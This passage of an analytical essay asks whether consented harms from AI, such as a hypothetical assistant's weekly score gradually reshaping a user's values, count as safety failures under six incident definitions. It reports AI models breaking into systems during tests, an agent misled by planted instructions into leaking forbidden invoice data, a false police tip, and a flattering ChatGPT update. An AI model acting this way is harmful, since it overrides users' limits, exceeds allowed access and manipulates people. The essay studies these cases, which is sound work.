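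Portable records are a more modest remedy. If Mara could take her calendar, budget and history to another service, leaving would be easier, and her provider would have more reason to listen to complaints. But if she also transfers three years of scores and the old assistant's profile of what she likes, the new assistant could judge her by the same past. It would be better if she could choose whether to move everything or only the underlying records. Switching also wouldn't free her from a shared false belief if the new assistant had learned it from the same people.

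These remedies do little about the society-wide loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because a person can leave a provider much more easily than an economy. For this larger problem, LaCroix proposes permanent institutions, including independent audits, incident reporting and public participation in deciding what AI systems should aim for. Such institutions could correct mistakes as they appear, but only while people still have enough influence to make governments and companies respond.

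## Do consented harms count? The definitions applied and the case argued

Portable records, an appeals process or a duty of loyalty could each help Mara even if nobody called her situation an AI safety failure. The label still affects who investigates, which research gets funded and what companies have to report. It isn't obvious whether the label fits her case, because she agreed to the scoring in three of the four versions of her story.

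### Eight cases under six definitions

The table below covers the four versions of Mara's story and four other cases: the break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests, the false tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police, the user who approved emailing a file without realising it held invoice data they had forbidden the agent to send, and the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter people.

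The table assumes that the score has made Mara's life worse, judged by the values she started with, that the managers in version 4 kept their prediction to themselves, and that the auditor received the invoice data. Without these assumptions, every answer would be "it depends". The table also leaves out when each law took effect and which systems it covers, so a "yes" means that the event fits the definition, even if no company had to report it.

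| Case | Intent-based | Harm-based | Catastrophe-only | OECD incident | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara 1: she doesn't know about the score | Probably | Yes | No | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Mara 2: she knows and can leave | Probably | Disputed | No | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Mara 3: she knows but can't contest it | Probably | Disputed | No | Disputed | Probably not | No |
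| Mara 4: the managers foresaw the change | Disputed | Probably | No | Disputed | Probably not | No |
| Break-ins during tests | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Disputed | Probably not |
| False tip to the police | Disputed | Disputed | No | No, a hazard | No | No |
| Approved steps, forbidden result | Disputed | Yes | No | Disputed | Probably not | No |
| ChatGPT's flattering update | Probably | Probably | No | Disputed | Probably not | No |

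The catastrophe-only definition excludes all eight cases, although people who favour it would still study the break-ins as a warning about future systems. California's definition probably excludes all eight too, mainly because nobody died or suffered a bodily injury. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". If loss of control was one of those kinds, the break-ins might have counted under an earlier draft.

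### The clauses that decide the disputed cases

The 2016 intent-based definition covers "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design. In versions 1 to 3, the company intended the scoring but not its effect on Mara. Most people would probably call that effect unintended, but someone who reads "behavior" narrowly could say that the assistant did what its designers wanted. In version 4, it is also unclear whether the effect was unintended, because the managers foresaw the change.

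Under both the intent-based and the harm-based definitions, whether the false tip counts as a safety failure depends on what "harmful" means, because the tip went to spam. For the invoice case, it depends on what counts as "poor design". An attacker planted the instructions that misled the agent, so people who separate safety from security would call it a security failure. But a better-designed agent wouldn't have followed instructions in a supplier's note.

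Under the harm-based definition, whether versions 2 and 3 count as failures depends on what "harm" means. If it means being worse off than one would otherwise have been, consent makes no difference. If it means a wrongful setback, as in Feinberg's strict sense, Mara's consent may remove the wrong. Her consent is less likely to remove it in version 4, where the managers withheld something she would have wanted to know. In the invoice case, the user had specifically refused to send the data, so their approval of the file doesn't excuse the result.

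The OECD's definition doesn't mention autonomy, so Mara's case counts only if it involves one of the harms the definition does list. In version 1, the best candidate is paragraph (c), which covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. European data protection law requires companies to tell people how they use their personal data, so secret scoring would probably break it. Version 1 would then be an incident because of the secrecy, regardless of the change in her values.

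Version 2 contains no such breach. Version 3 might, because the same law lets people take with them the data they supplied, such as Mara's calendar, but usually not scores the company derived from it. The invoice leak would also come under paragraph (c) if the data was about individuals, or under paragraph (d), on property, if somebody lost money. The ChatGPT update would count only if a user suffered psychological harm, which paragraph (a) includes.

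Mara's case may count in another way if cases like hers are common. In an annex, Perset and Aranda mention that AI may amplify the "erosion of ethical and cultural values", and they treat damage to a community's social fabric as a harm to the public interest. A single neglected friendship wouldn't qualify, but if most people in a town skipped birthday dinners to protect their scores, that might count as harm to communities under paragraph (d).

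The EU's definition requires "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads to one of four harms. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a system malfunctions when a function doesn't perform as intended or when the system falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. This gives Mara an argument, at least if the company promised in its documentation that the assistant would support users' own decisions. But she would still have to show one of the four harms, and a satisfied user doesn't have the kind of serious psychological disease that would count as one.

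### Do the break-ins count under EU law?

The break-ins don't fit easily into the four harms either. Nobody was hurt, and the Commission's draft would count breaches of rights only if they were "on a large scale". A breach involving several hundred rows of data may not be large enough.

OpenAI was involved as well as Anthropic. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents as a first test of the rules. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since,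 according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these events, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Act has exemptions for research, but the sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during the companies' internal research. If the Commission takes that approach, it may not need to decide whether the break-ins were serious incidents, because the complaint would be about how the companies managed the risk.

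### What consent, contestability and foresight change

The main difference between versions 1 and 2 of Mara's story is consent, which changes the harm-based verdict from "yes" to "disputed" and the OECD verdict from "probably" to "probably not".

Contestability matters much less. Only the OECD verdict changes between versions 2 and 3, and only because a data protection law happens to cover some of Mara's records. None of the six definitions mentions whether the people affected can challenge or undo the result.

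Foresight, which separates version 3 from version 4, strengthens the case for a failure under the harm-based definition but weakens it under the intent-based one. Defenders of the intent-based definition can reply that a company that predicts the damage and carries on has done something worse than cause an accident, and that other laws should deal with it. That is reasonable if those laws exist, but the last three columns of the table give little reason to think they do.

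### The argument

The case for counting some of these harms has four premises:

1. Losing control of one's values can be a harm.
2. Agreeing to a product is not agreeing to every later effect of it.
3. Consent justifies less when the person can't contest the result.
4. Preventing serious harms from AI is the task of AI safety.

So some consented harms are safety failures. This conclusion also depends on the harm-based definition, under which a safety failure is an instance of the harm that AI safety tries to prevent. Someone who defines failure by the designers' intentions could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion.

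"Consented harm" is ambiguous too. It can mean harm to someone who agreed to use a product, or harm that someone agreed to suffer. The argument is much stronger for harms to people who only agreed to use the product.

### Can losing control of one's values be a harm?

Whether consented harms count depends on what makes a life go well. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies several theories of welfare to the case of an AI that captures the people who can overrule it. If welfare is only feeling good, a captured person who feels fine has lost nothing. If welfare means getting what one would want when informed and free from manipulation, the manipulation is itself a loss. Capability theories measure welfare partly by the options a person can really use, so on these theories losing options is a loss even for someone who never misses them.

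Under the first of these theories, Mara loses nothing in any version, because she is satisfied. Under the informed-desire theory, she loses something if she would have wanted to keep her friendships had she been well informed. Under the capability theory, version 3 is worse than version 2 because she can no longer leave or correct a score. The capability theory is therefore the only one of the three under which being unable to contest the result is a harm in itself.

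The premise is only that losing control of one's values *can* be a harm, so anyone who rejects it completely must hold that such a loss is never a harm. Suppose an employer secretly gives its staff a pill that makes them love unpaid overtime. They stop seeing their children, but they feel better than ever. If feeling good is all that matters, the pill has made them better off. Few people would accept this, and those who do would presumably also have to approve of many pills with worse effects.

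A more practical objection is that Mara's later self endorses the change. She has tried both ways of living, and she prefers the one with the score. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) answers that apparent consent is "not evidence of autonomy", because a person may be entirely satisfied even after a system has gradually taken over their judgement. Each task the person hands over is small, but together they transfer control to the system. The paper would look at how the person reached the decision, including whether real alternatives existed, whether the reasons were their own and whether they could have disagreed.

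Satisfaction can be very weak evidence that a weekly score suits someone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of people say they are satisfied when the score suits them, and 80% say so when it has distorted their values. If both possibilities seemed equally likely for Mara beforehand, her satisfaction raises the probability that the score suits her from 50% to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%.

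A break from the assistant would be better evidence. Suppose that after two months without the score, 70% of the people it suits would ask for it back, compared with 20% of the people whose values it has distorted. If Mara asks for it back, the probability that it suits her rises from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 78%. She still decides for herself, but she does so when the score isn't there to influence her.

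*AI and My Values* (2026) gives some support to the idea that an AI's account of people can change how they see themselves. Participants read an AI's explanation of their values, based on their casual conversations with a chatbot, and some then explicitly revised their understanding of themselves. The paper warns that users may accept such verdicts as truth. But these participants may also have learned something true about themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI's influence made anyone worse off.

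### What agreeing to a product covers

Critics of the second premise can point out that adults accept unknown effects all the time. People who marry, emigrate or go to university can't predict all the ways they will change. If every unforeseen effect fell outside their consent, nobody could consent to anything important.

Marriage differs because most people know roughly how it changes a person, having watched their parents and friends and read about it in novels. Hardly anyone knows what three years of weekly scores do to a person. It seems reasonable to say that consent covers little beyond the effects a company has described and those that people generally know about.

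People can then consent to more as they learn more about the risks. If the effects of flattering assistants became as well known as those of cigarettes, people who kept using the assistants would be accepting more of the risk. Companies could speed this up by publishing what they know. The managers in version 4 withheld what they knew, so they can't reasonably claim that Mara accepted the change they predicted.

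*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, makes the stronger claim that even a well-informed user hasn't consented if the decision wasn't really their own. The paper is concerned with hidden influence, where people think an idea is their own although a system prompted it. Mara first agreed before the assistant had any influence on her, so hidden influence doesn't undermine that agreement. But it does cast doubt on any renewals, because by the third year the assistant has helped to form the judgement she uses to decide whether to continue.

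*Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes principles for Anthropic's Claude under which a harm can count for less if the person consented, for example when users want information that could hurt only themselves. Under the same principles, it also matters how many people a harm affects and whether Claude caused it directly, and Claude is generally held to a higher standard for things nobody instructed it to do. Mara asked for weekly plans, not new values, and her old friend didn't ask for anything. Her consent would therefore be one consideration among several under these principles.

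This premise is the hardest of the four to deny. It shows only that someone has to check whether Mara's consent covered the change in her, not that her consent failed to cover it.

### When there is no way out

Being able to contest a result limits how much a person risks by agreeing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the score doesn't suit Mara, in which case she loses 1 point of welfare a month. If she notices after three months and leaves, her expected loss is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points. If she can't leave for three years, her expected loss from the same product is 0.1 × 36 = 3.6 points, twelve times as much.

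People who worry about paternalism will reply that adults are allowed to make choices they can't undo, such as getting a tattoo, having children or agreeing to be sterilised. Giving Mara's agreement less weight because she can't reverse the result seems to treat her as less than competent.

But under this premise, consent still justifies something, though less. Doctors usually explain an irreversible operation more carefully than a reversible one, and patients sometimes have to wait before it goes ahead. Few people find this insulting, and the patient still makes the decision. By the same standard, the company in version 3 should have told Mara more than the company in version 2 did, because she had more to lose, but it told her the same amount.

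The remedies needn't restrict Mara either. A rule that lets her move her records would give her an extra option, whereas a ban on weekly scores would take them away from people who want them. But a company might charge more if its users could leave easily, and some people would prefer a cheap assistant that they can't easily leave. Forbidding that bargain is mildly paternalistic. A phone contract offers a similar bargain, but the customer can read the cost of leaving in it, whereas nobody can tell Mara what she would lose if her values changed.

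The calculation also shows a weakness in the premise. If Mara judges her life by the score and the score is rising, she will stay for all 36 months in version 2 and lose just as much as in version 3. The right to leave protects people much less when the product has changed their values than when it has merely disappointed them.

*AI and My Values* suggests helping such people notice by making systems' inferences about their values "visible, bounded, and revocable". Users could see what the system had inferred, limit its inferences and withdraw their permission. Visibility would help Mara most, for example if the assistant showed her each quarter how many invitations it had advised her to decline.

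Existing law requires much less. Under California's law, as AGORA reproduces it, a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish the model's intended uses and a way for people to contact the company. That would give Mara an address to write to, but the law doesn't require anyone to do anything about her letter.

### Is this a job for AI safety?

The fourth premise comes from Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who define AI safety by the aim of reducing harm from AI. The harms they describe already include "autonomy harms", a category they take from Weidinger and colleagues for cases where users rely too heavily on a model. They conclude that AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that AI safety funders should be open to projects unrelated to catastrophe.

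One could object that consumer protection already deals with products that hurt willing customers, such as slot machines and high-interest loans. Unlike AI safety researchers, consumer agencies can order refunds and strike out unfair contract terms. If Mara's problem is a subscription she can't easily cancel, a lawyer would help her more than an engineer would.

She may well need both a consumer agency and researchers who study reward functions and preference models. The agency could force the company to release her records, but it would probably struggle to work out whether the assistant's training rewards it for keeping people attached to their scores. The researchers know how to test this. Cars offer a precedent. Someone who buys a car with bad brakes can get a refund under consumer law, but somebody still has to design better brakes.

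Others would say the problem is political, because who may shape the values of millions of people is a question of legitimacy, which evidence of harm can't settle. Harding and Kirk-Giannini partly agree, because they place questions of power and legitimacy outside AI safety. They also exclude work on helping people flourish, and accountability insofar as it aims at justice for people AI has harmed.

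A company could use that last exclusion to argue that its assistant hasn't harmed Mara but has only failed to help her flourish, which isn't a safety failure. Whether this argument works depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the assistant. If she would have lost touch with her friends anyway, the company is right. If she would have kept them, the assistant has made her worse off, and her case is a harm even on this fairly strict division of labour.

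The political objection is right that AI safety can't settle everything about Mara's case. Researchers could establish that the score weakens friendships and still have no authority to decide whether a company may offer it. But the premise doesn't require that authority. It also doesn't imply that they should study Mara's case before biological weapons, since how much harm a project can prevent is a separate question from whether it belongs to the field.

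### Does the word still exclude anything?

If Mara's case counts, critics may fear that every regrettable use of a computer will count too, and that a word covering everything can't guide anyone. The premises exclude more than this suggests. Consider four people who use AI and might have some complaint about it:

- A man plays chess against an AI for four hours a day. He knows that he is neglecting his garden, and he could stop whenever he likes. His consent covers the effect and he can end it, so this isn't a failure.
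- A novelist's style changes after a year with an AI editor. Her old self would have liked the new style as much as she does now. Nothing has gone worse for her by either set of values, so there is no harm to classify.
- A driver can't appeal against the price that an insurer's AI model sets. The price is accurate and the driver would have paid the same elsewhere. This may be unjust, but unless lacking a say is itself a harm, it is a question about power.
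- A school requires a student to use an AI tutor, having promised that it would teach her to write. After two years she can't write a paragraph without it. She is worse off, nobody warned her, and she couldn't refuse. This counts.

The word "serious" in the fourth premise is hard to apply because the premises set no minimum for how much a person has to lose. Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether three years of missed dinners is enough. A database or a law would need a threshold, perhaps based on how many users lose contact with people they said they cared about. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, as is California's figure of 50 people.

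### How far the argument reaches

Version 4 is the clearest failure among the versions where Mara agreed. The managers profited from an effect that they knew about and she didn't, and she had no practical way to undo it. Version 3 is a weaker case because nobody concealed anything, but she still didn't agree to the change and couldn't easily reverse it.

Version 2 is a borderline case. Her agreement didn't cover an effect that nobody had foreseen, so the second premise applies. The third barely applies, since she could have left on any day of the three years. Version 2 should probably count as a failure only if the harm is large, or if the provider had data showing the drift in many users and didn't look at it.

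In a fifth version, the company tells Mara that most users come to live by their score within three years and see less of their friends, and it suggests she take a month to think it over. She replies that she wants exactly these changes, because her friends drink too much and she would like to be the sort of person who goes to bed early. She can leave whenever she likes, and after each year the company makes her spend two months without the score before deciding whether to renew.

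The argument gives no reason to call this a safety failure. She agreed to the change itself and can contest it, and the breaks give her a fair chance to notice if it doesn't suit her. Someone who defines harm purely as a setback could still enter her case in a database, and might learn something from it. But preventing the change would be hard paternalism, which the four premises don't support.

So the conclusion holds for many harms to people who agreed to use a product, but not for a harm that a competent, informed person agreed to suffer and could still escape. Most real cases will fall between these two, because companies rarely know enough about long-term effects to offer the fifth version.

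### Hazard, alignment failure or governance failure

People who think "safety failure" is too strong for Mara's case could use a narrower label. The choice affects what somebody has to prove and who is expected to respond:

| Label | What someone has to show | Who would mainly act | What Mara might get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | That harm is plausible | The provider's risk team | A review of the score, which she may never hear about |
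| Alignment failure | That the assistant doesn't serve the values it should | Developers and researchers | A version trained towards a different goal |
| Governance failure | That nobody has to answer to the people affected | Legislators and regulators | Appeals and portable records |
| Safety failure | That harm happened and the AI contributed to it | Investigators, as well as all of the above | An investigation and an entry in the record |

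"Hazard" is the easiest label to defend because it doesn't require proof of harm. A hazard can also prompt a report to regulators. Hennis describes how OpenAI sent the Commission a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. The event didn't clearly meet the legal definition of a serious incident, because nobody had died and no critical infrastructure had stopped working.

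The AI Act doesn't mention near misses, but Hennis points out that the EU's Code of Practice does in three places. Companies that sign the Code have to consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can also be a reason to reassess the company's whole safety framework or update its report on a model. The Code also suggests monitoring public forums, where users might mention that they no longer see their friends. So if the Code covered Mara's provider, classifying her case as a hazard could lead the company to consider it long before any regulator did.

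The label "hazard" fits less well once the harm has happened. After three years, Mara has already neglected her friends, so calling her case only a hazard would record it as something that might still go wrong.

"Alignment failure" directs attention to the assistant's training. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research, finds that autonomy is one of the main reasons people work on alignment. It mostly means the autonomy of AI agents that act independently, not of people who have stopped doing so, so the finding gives Mara little support. The review also includes an idea closer to her case, moral deskilling, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor has written about. This is the possibility that long interaction with autonomous agents damages people's own morals.

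The label "misaligned" would be useful if it led developers to train an assistant on something other than the weekly score, but they would first have to choose what the assistant should be aligned with. If the target is to plan Mara's weeks as she asked, the assistant was always aligned. If the target is the company's profit, version 4 may be the best-aligned of the four. The label fits only if the assistant was supposed to serve her values over several years, and then someone has to choose between her old values and her new ones. The label also gives her no right to appeal, since developers can improve an assistant without consulting her.

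"Governance failure" suits versions 3 and 4 best. It requires showing only that Mara had no way to challenge the score, not that the score made her life worse. *Situating Vulnerability* supports this approach, arguing that disclosure alone isn't enough for people whose judgement a system has taken over. The Commission may take a similar view of the break-ins if it decides that the companies assessed the risks badly. But the label doesn't fit version 2, where the company disclosed everything and let Mara leave freely. If something went wrong there, it was in the product and its effect on her.

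More than one of these labels can apply to the same case. A plane crash is still a safety failure when investigators blame a faulty sensor, a careless airline and a weak regulator. Similarly, Mara's case could be a governance failure because she couldn't appeal, an alignment failure because of how the company trained the assistant, and a safety failure because she ended up worse off.

The choice of label would affect which evidence is kept. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the provider of a high-risk system has to investigate a serious incident and assess the risk. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, such as changing log files, overwriting training data or disabling monitoring tools. Personal assistants like Mara's are probably exempt, but they may need such a rule more than most systems do. A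 car crash usually leaves a wreck to examine, but an assistant that changes someone over three years may go through dozens of updates. If the company keeps neither the old versions nor the logs, nobody will be able to find out which of them caused the harm.
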